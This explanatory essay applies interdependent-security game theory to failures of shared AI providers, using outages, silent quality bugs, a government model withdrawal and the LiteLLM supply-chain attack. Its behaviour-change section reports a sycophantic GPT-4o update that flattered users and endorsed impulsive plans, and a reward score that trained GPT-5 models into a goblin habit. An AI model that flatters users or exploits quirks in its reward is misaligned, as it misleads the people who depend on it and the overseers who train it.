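# Applying interdependent security models to failures of shared AI providers

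## Interdependent security and dependence on a shared AI provider

Interdependent security arises when one party's risk, and so its return on protection, depends on whether others protect themselves. An airline that screens its own passengers' luggage can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from a less careful airline. A flat with sprinklers can still burn when the flat next door catches fire. The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal built a formal model of such cases in the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They found that every firm may leave itself unprotected even though every firm would be better off if all of them paid for protection.

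Many organisations now run products and internal work on AI models that outside companies train and operate, so a fault in one model can affect many of them. Kunreuther and Heal's model seems a natural tool for analysing this risk, and some writers already use it that way. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) takes from it the idea of an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the decider. The paper uses this as the mechanism behind a theorem on underinvestment in security, which means spending less on protection than would minimise the total cost to everyone affected. But Kunreuther and Heal's model grew out of bombs, fires and computer viruses, which strike suddenly and travel along links that can be mapped. An AI model's behaviour may go wrong gradually, without obvious signs, and for all its users at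 once. How much of the original reasoning carries over depends on which of Kunreuther and Heal's assumptions still hold, and checking them requires the exact form of the game.

### User firms and shared providers

A shared AI provider is a company whose AI model or service many otherwise separate organisations rely on. A user firm is an organisation that builds on or works with such a provider's model. Several layers of business lie around and between the two. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) starts upstream with companies that design and make chips, such as NVIDIA and TSMC. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure rent out the computing capacity used to train and run models. Model providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral sell access to the models. Application builders turn that access into products, and ordinary businesses buy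 the products. The layers can overlap, since one company can rent out computers, train models and sell applications, and Cen and colleagues prefer to call the supply chain a network.

Suppose a bank buys a customer-service tool from a company that buys access to a model, and the model's provider rents its computers from a cloud company. The bank has a contract with the tool's maker but may have no dealings with the provider whose model answers its customers. *FIFAI II*, a report by Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, describes a workshop held by the regulator whose participants thought such "nth party" dependencies add to the risk for the financial system as a whole. Switching models can also be expensive if developers have built an application around one model's quirks, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025).

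Many financial firms depend on the same few AI providers. Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, surveyed financial firms and found that 63% run internal workflows on external foundation models, the large general-purpose models that these providers sell. About 76% of the firms used OpenAI, 57% Google and 35% Anthropic, and the three largest cloud companies served more than 80%. In the Bank of Canada's *Financial System Survey Highlights 2026* (2026), financial firms named concentration among a few AI and cloud suppliers as a concern.

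*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, reports less concentration. On OpenRouter, a platform that routes requests to many different models, the largest provider had only 19% of usage and no other reached 16%. These figures conflict with the survey's less than they seem to, because the two sources measure different things. The survey counts every firm that uses a provider, and its percentages total well over 100 because many firms use several. OpenRouter's figures divide up the volume of use on one platform, among customers who have already chosen to shop around. The survey's method is more relevant to how many firms a single provider's failure would affect, though it doesn't measure how badly each firm would suffer.

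### The game for two firms

A game, in the economist's sense, consists of players, the choices open to each, and the result that each player gets from every combination of choices. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, a working paper that they revised for a journal article, Kunreuther and Heal (2003), begin with two identical airlines. Each must decide whether to install a system for screening the bags that its own passengers check in. They decide at the same moment, without talking to each other, and each cares only about its expected cost, the average over what might happen. Four quantities describe the situation:

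- p is the chance that an unprotected firm suffers a loss that starts at home, such as a bomb that goes off on the plane of the airline that accepted it.
- q is the chance that a firm suffers a loss that comes from an unprotected neighbour. It covers the whole chain of events: the neighbour accepts the dangerous bag, passes it on, and the bag explodes on the other airline's plane.
- L is the size of the loss.
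- c is the cost of protection.

Protection reduces the firm's own p to zero and stops the firm from passing trouble to its neighbour. It doesn't protect the firm from trouble that comes from outside, because Kunreuther and Heal assume that airlines have no time to screen transferred bags. Heal and Kunreuther describe a real case of this in *Game Theory and Interdependencies*. In 1988, terrorists destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie with a bomb in a bag they had checked in with a carrier in Malta that had minimal security. The bag went through Frankfurt to London, and neither airport inspected it because each relied on the check at the point of origin.

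If both firms protect, each pays c and expects no further loss. If only one protects, it pays c and still expects to lose qL, because its screening does not stop bombs that arrive from the other firm. The other firm saves the cost of protection, expects to lose pL to a bomb it let in itself, and faces no danger from the firm that protected. If neither protects, each expects to lose pL + (1 − p)qL. The factor (1 − p) is there because a plane can blow up only once, so a bomb from the other firm matters only if a bomb the firm let in itself has not already destroyed the plane.

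Kunreuther and Heal illustrate this with p = 0.1, q = 0.2, L = 1000 and c = 95. The expected cost to one firm is then as follows.

| | The other firm protects | The other firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| This firm protects | 95 | 95 + 200 = 295 |
| This firm does not | 100 | 100 + 0.9 × 200 = 280 |

Before subtracting its cost, protection is worth 100 to a firm when the other firm also protects, because it reduces the expected loss from 100 to zero. When the other firm does not protect, it is worth only 80, because it reduces the expected loss from 280 to 200. In general, the two values are pL and p(1 − q)L. The second value is lower because protection against a bomb from the firm itself is wasted whenever a bomb from the other firm would have destroyed the plane anyway, which happens with probability q.

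The price of 95 falls between 80 and 100, so each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If it expects the other to protect, it pays 95 to avoid an expected loss of 100. If it expects the other not to, it doesn't pay, because protection would reduce its expected loss by only 80. Both protecting and neither protecting are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its own choice alone. The firms' combined expected cost is 190 when both protect and 560 when neither does, but neither has a reason to protect first, which economists call a coordination problem.

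The game changes with the price of protection. Below 80, protection is a dominant strategy: each firm does better to protect whatever the other does, so both protect. Between 100 and 280, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. At a price of 150, for example, each does better to go unprotected even if the other protects, so both go unprotected and bear a cost of 280 each, when protecting would have cost them 150 each. Above 280, protection costs more than it saves, so the firms are right not to buy it.

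The middle two cases need different remedies. At 95, a believable assurance that the other firm will protect is enough to get a firm to protect too. At 150, a firm with that assurance still saves money by doing nothing, so somebody has to pay or compel it to protect.

### From two firms to ten

With more firms, the result depends on how a loss travels. Suppose ten airlines exchange luggage and none of them screens it. A dangerous bag that leaves one airline can go to any of the nine others, so the chance that a given airline receives it is q/9. Kunreuther and Heal write X for the expected loss that the others together put on an airline that has protected itself. With n airlines, none of the others protected,

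X = [1 − (1 − q/(n − 1))^(n−1)] L,

and the airline protects only if c is less than p(L − X). For ten airlines and the same numbers as before, X is about 183 and the threshold is about 81.7. (The working paper gives X as 18.4, a misprint; that is roughly p times the correct figure.) With two airlines the threshold was 80, so eight more unprotected airlines have made protection very slightly more attractive. A bomb destroys one plane however many airlines there are, and each new airline is one more place where it might end up instead. As n grows without limit, the threshold settles at about 81.9.

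A computer network behaves quite differently. A virus that enters through one machine can go on to infect all the rest, and its power to do damage does not run out after the first victim. Each of the nine unprotected neighbours now threatens the firm with the full probability q, so

X = [1 − (1 − q)^(n−1)] L.

With ten firms, this comes to about 866, and the threshold falls to about 13.4. The threshold tends to zero as more firms join, so at any positive price, a firm will not buy protection if the network is large enough and nobody else protects.

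The same formulas give the value of protection to one firm among ten when only some of the other nine lack it.

| Other firms without protection | Value of protection, airline case | Value of protection, network case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 97.8 | 80 |
| 3 | 93.5 | 51.2 |
| 5 | 89.4 | 32.8 |
| 9 | 81.7 | 13.4 |

At a price of 95, an airline will screen its bags as long as no more than two of the others fail to, while a firm on the network will protect itself only if all nine others do. Even at a price of 20, which every airline would readily pay, a network in which no firm protects itself can stay that way, with each firm bearing an expected loss of about 879.

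The 13.4 figure should be treated with caution because it assumes that q is larger than p. In the journal version of their article, Kunreuther and Heal point out that q cannot exceed p in a network, since a machine has to catch a virus before it can spread one. With the journal version's values of p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, the threshold falls from 200 to about 77.5 for ten firms. This decline is more gradual, but the threshold still approaches zero as the network grows.

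### Firms that differ, and tipping

Identical firms always end up making the same choice. If protection pays for a firm while one other is unprotected, it pays even more once that other firm has joined in, so a mixture of the two choices cannot last. Real firms differ, and for them it helps to have the general version of the game, which Kearns and Ortiz, in *Algorithms for Interdependent Security Games*, wrote down for any number of players. Each firm i has its own p, L and c, and each pair of firms has its own chance q(j,i) that a loss passes from j to i. Their cost formula reduces to a short rule. Firm i protects when its cost is below

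p(i) × L(i) × the product of (1 − q(j,i)) over every unprotected firm j.

The product is the chance that no neighbour brings firm i down anyway. Both columns of the table above follow from this rule. So does tipping, in which a few parties protect first and move the group from an equilibrium without protection to one with it.

Heal and Kunreuther (2004) give an example with three airlines in *Interdependent Security*, a general version of the model. Airlines 1 and 2 each have a home risk of 0.1, a loss of 1000, a protection cost of 85, and a 0.1 chance of passing a bomb to any given other airline. Airline 3 is more dangerous, with a 0.3 chance of passing a bomb to each of the others. When no airline protects, protection is worth 1000 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 63 to airline 1, and the same to airline 2, so neither will spend 85. If a regulator or a trade association makes airline 3 protect, the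 factor 0.7 disappears and the value rises to 90, so protection becomes worth buying for airlines 1 and 2.

Protection would cost airline 3 200, and it would not have invested on its own. But its investment reduces the expected cost to each of the other two airlines from 433 to 85, so they could have paid airline 3 to invest and still been much better off. If protection costs airline 2 95 instead of 85, the airlines invest one after another. Airline 3's investment leads airline 1 to invest, which then makes protection worth 100 to airline 2. Heal and Kunreuther call this a cascade.

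Heal and Kunreuther also prove that, under some symmetry conditions, the smallest group able to tip the rest is the cheapest to persuade. They later published this result in *Modeling Interdependent Risks* (2007). All of these results require losses that do not simply add up; if two losses do twice the damage of one, the proof of tipping fails.

A simulation by Kearns and Ortiz shows that tipping can happen in a realistic network as well as in a three-firm example. They took 35,362 flight reservations made on one day in August 2002 and used the passengers' transfers among 122 carriers to estimate how often bags move between each pair. In the simulation, the small carriers soon settled on full protection, while the thirteen largest, which receive many transferred bags, settled on none. When the researchers fixed the three largest at full protection, all the others followed, whatever their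 starting point. Although the pattern of links came from real data, Kearns and Ortiz chose the home risk (0.01 for every carrier) and the price of protection (0.009 of the loss) for illustration, so that protection would be just worth buying for a firm with no unprotected neighbours. The simulation therefore does not estimate how often real industries are close enough to the threshold for a few firms to tip the rest.

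### What the game takes for granted

Five assumptions do most of the work, and each of them is open to doubt when the thing that fails is an AI provider.

- The loss is a yes-or-no event. A plane crashes or it does not, and there are no half-crashes and no slow declines.
- One loss is as bad as several. A second bomb on the same plane adds nothing to the damage, which is why the factor (1 − p) appears in the costs.
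- The links are known. Each firm knows which others can pass a loss to it, and losses reach it from outside only through those others.
- The probabilities are known, and they stay fixed whatever the firms do. Kunreuther and Heal give every firm perfect information about the risks and about the cost of protection.
- Each firm can buy protection for itself. The protection is all or nothing, and it removes the firm's home risk completely.

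The basic game also has only one period and players who weigh costs and benefits correctly. Heal and Kunreuther admit that real managers may be short-sighted or lack money, either of which would lead to less protection than the model predicts.

Some of these assumptions mostly simplify the algebra. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) argue that three features are enough to make underinvestment possible: non-additive damage, risk that depends on what others do, and an element of chance. They also relax the assumption of fixed probabilities by having terrorists look for the weakest airline. Each airline that protects itself then makes the remaining ones likelier targets, which strengthens their incentive to protect themselves and makes tipping easier.

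### Vaccination, where the incentive runs the other way

Interdependence can strengthen the incentive to protect as well as weaken it. Suppose that two people can each catch a disease from the environment with probability p = 0.2, that q = 0.1 is the chance that one of them catches it there and infects the other, and that illness causes a loss of 1000. A perfect vaccine stops infection from either source. It is worth 200 to one person if the other is vaccinated and 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 280 if the other is not, because it then also prevents infection from that person. With the same numbers, baggage screening is worth 200 when the neighbour screens and 180 when it does not.

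So when others don't protect themselves, a vaccine becomes more valuable and baggage screening less valuable. The equilibria also differ. At a vaccine price between 200 and 280, one of the two people gets vaccinated and the other relies on that. There is no good equilibrium that a push could bring about, and Heal and Kunreuther show that tipping cannot occur. Too few people may still get vaccinated. At a price of 300, neither person does, and their joint expected cost is 560, although a single vaccination would reduce it to 500.

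The two cases differ in whether protection stops losses that come from others, and the industry itself matters little. El Al, the Israeli airline, screened transferred bags as well as its own, so Heal and Kunreuther put it in the same class as the vaccinated patient. Analysts therefore have to work out the direction of the incentive separately for each kind of protection, including each kind that a user firm might buy against failures of its AI provider.

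### Insurance and liability

Kunreuther and Heal consider how insurers and courts could in principle correct the underinvestment. An insurer normally pays for its own client's losses, whoever caused them. In the two-firm example, it can therefore offer a client that protects itself a discount of only 80 while the neighbour stays unprotected, which is less than the 95 that protection costs. A single insurer that covered both firms could require both to protect themselves and give each a discount of 100.

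In theory, liability would work even better. A firm that had to pay for the damage it passed on would protect itself whenever c was below (p + q)L, which is 300 here. But someone must first establish where the loss came from. In the Pan Am case that took many months of expert forensic work, even though the investigators had a physical bag to trace. Kunreuther and Heal conclude that the expense of such disputes favours a system in which each firm bears its own losses unless another was clearly negligent. Such a system leaves the externality in place.

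A fine on unprotected firms avoids the difficulty, since a regulator needs to know only which firms have protection. With ten firms and a price of 95, a fine of a little over 13 would be enough in the airline case, but the network case would require a fine of about 82.

### Five predictions

The game yields five predictions that one can check against the failures of a shared AI provider.

1. Private choice gives too little protection. Each firm weighs its own losses and leaves out those it passes on. The prediction is weaker where an attacker picks his targets. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a model of AI and cyberattacks, has firms spending too much on private defences, each trying not to be the easiest victim, and too little on detection that they could share. The first half of that is a formal result. The second is an argument by analogy.

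2. Other firms' neglect lowers a firm's own return on protection. In the two-firm example the return falls from 100 to 80. The prediction depends on protection that leaves the firm open to losses from outside, and it reverses for anything that works like a vaccine.

3. There are two equilibria, one with protection and one without, and tipping can move firms from the worse to the better. This holds only for a middle range of prices, from 80 to 100 in the example.

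4. The incentive to protect shrinks as unprotected parties multiply. In a group of fixed size this is true of airlines and networks alike. When the group itself grows, it is true only where one breach can reach everyone.

5. Insurance and liability fail to correct the underinvestment when nobody can trace the source of a loss. The harder it is to show which firm a failure came from, or that a failure took place at all, the less either of them can do.

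## Sorting provider failures by how they start, show and spread

An AI provider's failure may fit some of the standard game's assumptions and violate others. Before choosing a model, an analyst can ask whether the failure starts suddenly or builds up gradually, who can see it and when, whether it spreads from user to user or reaches them at the same time, and who can fix it.

### Four questions

An outage that starts at a known minute fits the game's yes-or-no loss fairly well. A model whose answers get slightly worse each week fits badly, because there is no single event to assign the probability p to, and the damage depends on how long the decline lasts. Distinguishing a fault from the harm it does also helps, because a programming mistake may do nothing for months until an unrelated change exposes it.

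The provider, the user firm and the firm's customers may learn of a failure at different times, and some may never learn of it. A silent failure produces no error message or outage, so users may not know it has happened. Kunreuther and Heal did not need to ask who notices a loss, because a plane crash is obvious to everyone.

We can tell how a failure spreads by asking whether perfect protection at one user firm would have made the others safer. If so, the failure spreads by contagion, passing along links between users. Otherwise it has a common cause, meaning one fault that strikes many parties at once without passing between them. Dangerous baggage is an example of contagion, because an airline that catches a bomb also protects the next airline that would have carried it. A server outage at a provider has a common cause, because no customer's precautions can keep the servers running for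 the others.

A user firm usually cannot repair a model that runs on another company's computers. It may be able to limit the damage by checking the model's answers or keeping a second provider ready, but the fault remains for everyone else. An airline's screening system, by contrast, removes a danger at its origin.

### Outages

OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025) describes a very simple provider failure. An API is the channel through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. At 1 p.m. Pacific time on 24 June 2025, a misconfigured routing rule began sending much of OpenAI's API traffic to the wrong servers. Most requests of one common type failed until OpenAI removed the rule 13 minutes later. The failure started at a known minute, caused errors immediately and affected many customers at once, and only OpenAI could end it.

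The events of 3 September 2026 are harder to sort because three providers failed within a few hours of each other. Anthropic began to investigate errors in several Claude models at 13:26 UTC, according to the status updates in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), and the errors ended at 16:16. SpaceXAI's Grok started to fail at about 13:30, and some of its services stayed down for three and a half hours. Errors began in OpenAI's ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, at 14:43. OpenAI applied a fix at 15:17 but later recorded another period of errors.

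According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue, SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, and OpenAI blamed a routing error. No one has published a common cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that some users also complained about Google's Gemini, but that Google acknowledged no incident.

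Two of the three failures, SpaceXAI's and Anthropic's, may be connected. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* reports that SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), a profile of a large SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis, lists Anthropic among the companies that used it in August. Anthropic therefore relied on a competitor's computers for some of its work, but this shared dependency does not establish that the Memphis outage caused Claude's errors. Anthropic did not name any outside supplier, and its status page showed trouble a few minutes before SpaceXAI's did. That order is also weak evidence, since status pages can lag behind events.

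Mark Tauschek, an analyst at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, suggests another possible link in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (2026). He notes that users and automatic retries may have moved traffic from the failing services to the others and strained them, which would be contagion between providers. However, he wrote without OpenAI's explanation of a routing error, which is different from an overload.

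Tauschek also describes an earlier outage in which the dependency is clear. In June 2025 a faulty policy update spread through Google Cloud's systems worldwide within seconds and set off a software defect. Cloudflare, a separate company that carries much of the internet's traffic, then lost several services because one of its systems relied on outside storage that failed during the incident. How to classify this failure depends on whom the analyst treats as the players. It was contagion if they are the two suppliers, since the failure passed from Google Cloud to Cloudflare, but a common cause if they are firms that bought from both and thought of them as alternatives, since one fault damaged both suppliers.

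Cursor was a user firm in the failure of 3 September, since its coding tool gives customers access to Claude, among other things. At 14:17 it told customers that an "upstream Anthropic issue" was causing errors, according to the log in Pingoru's *Elevated errors for Anthropic Models* (2026). Anthropic had begun investigating 51 minutes earlier. Cursor monitored the recovery, referred people to Anthropic's status page and closed its own incident at 16:31, a quarter of an hour after Claude's trouble ended. The failure spread from provider to user firm to customer. The log shows no sign that it also spread from Cursor to other user firms.

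Even a plain outage can break the game's assumption that one loss is as bad as several. A firm that used Claude as its main model on 3 September and kept ChatGPT in reserve had a backup for the first 77 minutes of Claude's trouble, but may have had neither service for the next 34 minutes (the outages were partial, so some users kept access). Losing one service does such a firm little harm, while losing both may stop its work. The more likely the backup is to fail, the more the firm gains from keeping the main model running, whereas in the airline game danger from elsewhere makes a firm's own protection less valuable.

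### Worse answers without an error message

Between August and early September 2025, three separate bugs made some of Claude's answers worse while the service stayed up. Anthropic described the bugs in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), published on 17 September.

| Bug | What went wrong | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Some requests went to servers meant for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished installing the fix on 18 September |
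| Corrupted text | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler bug | The system sometimes discarded the most probable next word | Haiku 3.5, until 4 September; probably Opus 3, until 12 September, and some Sonnet 4 requests |

The misrouting bug at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. On Amazon's Bedrock, the share peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. Two firms using the same model could therefore have been affected very differently, depending on where they bought access.

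The share of requests affected can make a fault look narrower than it is. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of misrouting, a user would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request after only 45 requests. The chances were not independent, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. Some users therefore received a run of poor answers while others received none. An analyst cannot take p for a user firm directly from the provider's traffic figures.

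It is also not obvious when the compiler bug began. In December 2024 Anthropic installed a workaround for a related problem, which happened to hide the bug. Its engineers removed the workaround in late August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug was at least eight months old by the time it began to harm users.

Anthropic's internal tests did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores the final result may show nothing wrong. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, a difficulty that Willison (2025) highlights in *Anthropic*. The three bugs overlapped, producing what Anthropic called "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause" (quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure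 Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025). When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine traffic change.

Users noticed the problem during their ordinary work. By late August, developers were posting examples of bad code and contradictory answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. They couldn't tell what had gone wrong, and some suspected Anthropic of cutting quality on purpose. Anthropic denied ever doing so.

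The case changed class on 9 September, when Anthropic described two of the bugs in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). That was 35 days after the misrouting began and five days after it was corrected. Until then, a user firm with poor results could not easily tell a fault at Anthropic from ordinary variation or a mistake in its own instructions to the model. Afterwards it knew which models and dates to suspect and could check its work from those days. For most users the information came too late to prevent the harm. Opus 3 was an exception, since Anthropic discovered only on 12 September that the compiler bug affected that model too. Anyone who models the whole episode needs separate assumptions for the periods before and after the announcement.

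Seven months later, Anthropic published a second account of this kind, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026), which traces a new wave of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API. Tools that firms had built on the API were therefore unaffected, although those firms' programmers may have encountered the changes in Claude Code. Anthropic did not say what share of traffic the changes affected.

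On 4 March Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does in Claude Code before answering, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear to freeze. A notice in the product explained the change, and any user could reverse it with a setting. Most left the setting alone, though some of them may have preferred faster answers. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April after complaints. One user's setting doesn't affect other users, so there is no interdependence to model.

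The change of 26 March was a silent failure. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. A bug made the program keep deleting reasoning at every later turn. The model kept working but steadily lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained of forgetfulness and repetition. The bug passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test because it appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from Anthropic's staff. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed it on 10 April.

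On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction for the model to keep its text short, including a limit of 25 words between actions. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. When Anthropic later ran a wider set of tests, one of them showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

Because the three changes reached different users at different times, they looked to outsiders like one vague decline in quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) notes that users reported very different symptoms depending on when they used the tool and which features they used. Anthropic credited users who had sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. Some critics thought the company had been slow to tell customers, which it disputed in a statement to Fortune (2026).

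In both years, unpaid users did much of the detection. A firm that reports a fault helps every other customer of the provider, which is a positive externality. Relying on user reports also biases the record. Anthropic found these faults because enough people complained, and a fault that annoyed nobody could have lasted longer or never been found.

### Changes in behaviour

A model can also go wrong while its servers and software work as intended. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The withdrawal took about a day.

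The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release was specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good scores and released the update.

This failure began suddenly and reached ChatGPT's users at the same time, and only OpenAI could undo it. Its visibility is harder to classify, because anyone could read the flattering answers and many people recognised the pattern within days, but error-monitoring software would have recorded normal service. The harm also depends on how a firm uses the model, so the same sycophancy can cause a large loss L for a firm that advises people in distress and almost none for one that sorts invoices.

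OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger change that built up over several model versions. The company's GPT-5 models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find this especially alarming. These mentions increased again with GPT-5.4, and staff looked for a cause.

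They found that the words clustered in answers to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. This setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The habit came from reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI had built one such score to encourage the Nerdy style. When staff compared answers to the same tasks, they found that in 76.2% of the datasets the score tended to be higher for answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin. OpenAI applied this score only in training for the Nerdy personality, but over the course of training, mentions of these creatures rose by nearly the same proportion whether or not the model had instructions to be nerdy.

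Developers then trained the model further on some of its own answers. A search of the answers used to train GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone knew the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction for Codex to suppress such mentions.

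Comparisons of answers to the same tasks provide good evidence that the score encouraged the habit. The role of the reused examples is less certain. OpenAI found the words in the training data but did not report training a second version of GPT-5.5 without them to see whether the habit disappeared.

The goblins did little harm, and they are useful mainly because they are easy to count, which reveals an otherwise hidden process. The habit did pass along a link, but the link ran from one version of a model to the next. Model lineage is the descent of one AI model from another through shared weights, training data, or training on the other's outputs, and experiments have followed other traits along such routes. Each new version brought the habit to all its users at once. A firm that declined to use GPT-5.1 would not have protected other users from the goblins in GPT-5.5. Repair was also slower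 than in the other cases. OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update in about a day because it had an earlier version to return to, but GPT-5.5 had already learned the habit, and an instruction could only hide it.

### Loss of access by government order

User firms can also lose access to a model that still works. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days, whereas the outages of 3 September lasted a few hours.

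The withdrawal began on a known date, and nobody who relied on the models could miss it. A single decision cut off their users, and one firm's precautions could not have preserved access for another. The withdrawal stands apart because Anthropic could not have reversed it through better engineering. The models could return only if the government changed its decision. A user firm could turn to another model, though switching can be expensive. A second American provider would be a less reliable backup against this danger than against a broken server, because the same government could issue a similar order to both.

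### The cases compared

There is no evidence in any of these incidents that one user firm passed the failure to another, which is the central mechanism in the airline game. But this is a small sample of failures that were noticed and reported, so we cannot use it to estimate how common such contagion is. A provider may also find it easier to trace a fault in its own servers than a bad answer that has moved through several of its customers' systems.

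The last column of the table lists which of these features each case shares with the standard game: a sudden start, a loss visible to everyone concerned, spread from one player to another, and protection that each player can buy for itself. A backup provider does not count as protection here, because it does not change the failure itself.

| Case | How it began | Who could see it, and when | How it reached users | Who could repair it | Shared with the standard game |
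|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb in a transferred bag | At a moment | Everyone, at once | From airline to airline | Each airline, by screening its own passengers' bags | All four |
| Claude, Grok and ChatGPT outages, 3 September 2026 | At a moment for each service | Users and providers, within minutes or hours | Together for each provider's users; no published cause common to all three | Each provider | Sudden start, visible loss |
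| Claude bugs while silent, from 5 August 2025 | With software changes, then grew | Some users, from symptoms; internal tests missed them | Together, at different rates on different platforms | Anthropic | None fully |
| The same bugs once public, from 9 September 2025 | As above; mostly over by this date | Anyone who read the incident log | As above | Anthropic | Visible loss |
| Claude Code, less reasoning by default, 4 March 2026 | At a moment | Users, from a notice in the product | Together | Anthropic, or each user with a setting | Sudden start, visible loss, own protection |
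| Claude Code, deleted reasoning, 26 March 2026 | At a moment, then built up within each session | Users who returned to idle sessions, from symptoms | Together, but only in such sessions | Anthropic | None fully |
| Claude Code, limits on length, 16 April 2026 | At a moment | Users, from symptoms; Anthropic, after wider tests | Together | Anthropic | Sudden start |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o, April 2025 | At a moment | Users, within days; standard tests missed it | Together | OpenAI | Sudden start, partly visible loss |
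| Goblins in GPT-5 models, from November 2025 | Built up over several versions | Users and staff, gradually | From one model version to the next, then to users together | OpenAI, slowly | None fully |
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models, 12 June to 1 July 2026 | At a moment | Everyone, at once | Together | The US government | Sudden start, visible loss |

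## Modelling failures that pass from one user to another

The standard game should fit an AI failure best when the failure moves from one organisation to the next, as the bomb did. Failures might spread this way between firms that use AI because they install the same software packages, their agents act on one another's messages, or they switch to the same few rivals when a provider fails. Shared software has already caused a large and well-documented failure. There is much less evidence on agents and shifts in demand.

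### Shared software packages

LiteLLM is a free library for connecting applications to many different AI services. On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two versions of it that contained code for stealing passwords and access keys. Both appeared on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran on their own software. Someone had compromised Trivy, which exposed a key that allowed uploads to PyPI in LiteLLM's name. PyPI also traces malicious versions of telnyx, another popular package, to the Trivy compromise. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), published during the investigation, names Trivy as the suspected source.

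Stolen keys let such a failure keep spreading. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers use them to publish malicious versions of other packages, which then steal more keys from the people who install them.

Users downloaded the bad LiteLLM versions more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. LiteLLM puts the exposure at only about 40 minutes, including in *Security Townhall Updates*, by its chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). PyPI's longer period fits the download count better. Developers normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or roughly 1,700 times a minute. Over 40 minutes, 119,000 downloads would be almost 3,000 a minute, well above that rate. Over two and a half hours, they come to about 780 a minute, a little under half the usual rate, which is plausible because only installations that asked for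 the newest version would have received the bad code.

Download counts do not measure how many firms the attack harmed, since automated systems may install the same package many times a day. Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to train AI models, told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. That figure is Mercor's own, and The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports the same statement. Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and unconfirmed reports say the breach exposed some customers' data. If those reports are right, the failure passed from Trivy to LiteLLM, then to Mercor, and then to the AI companies.

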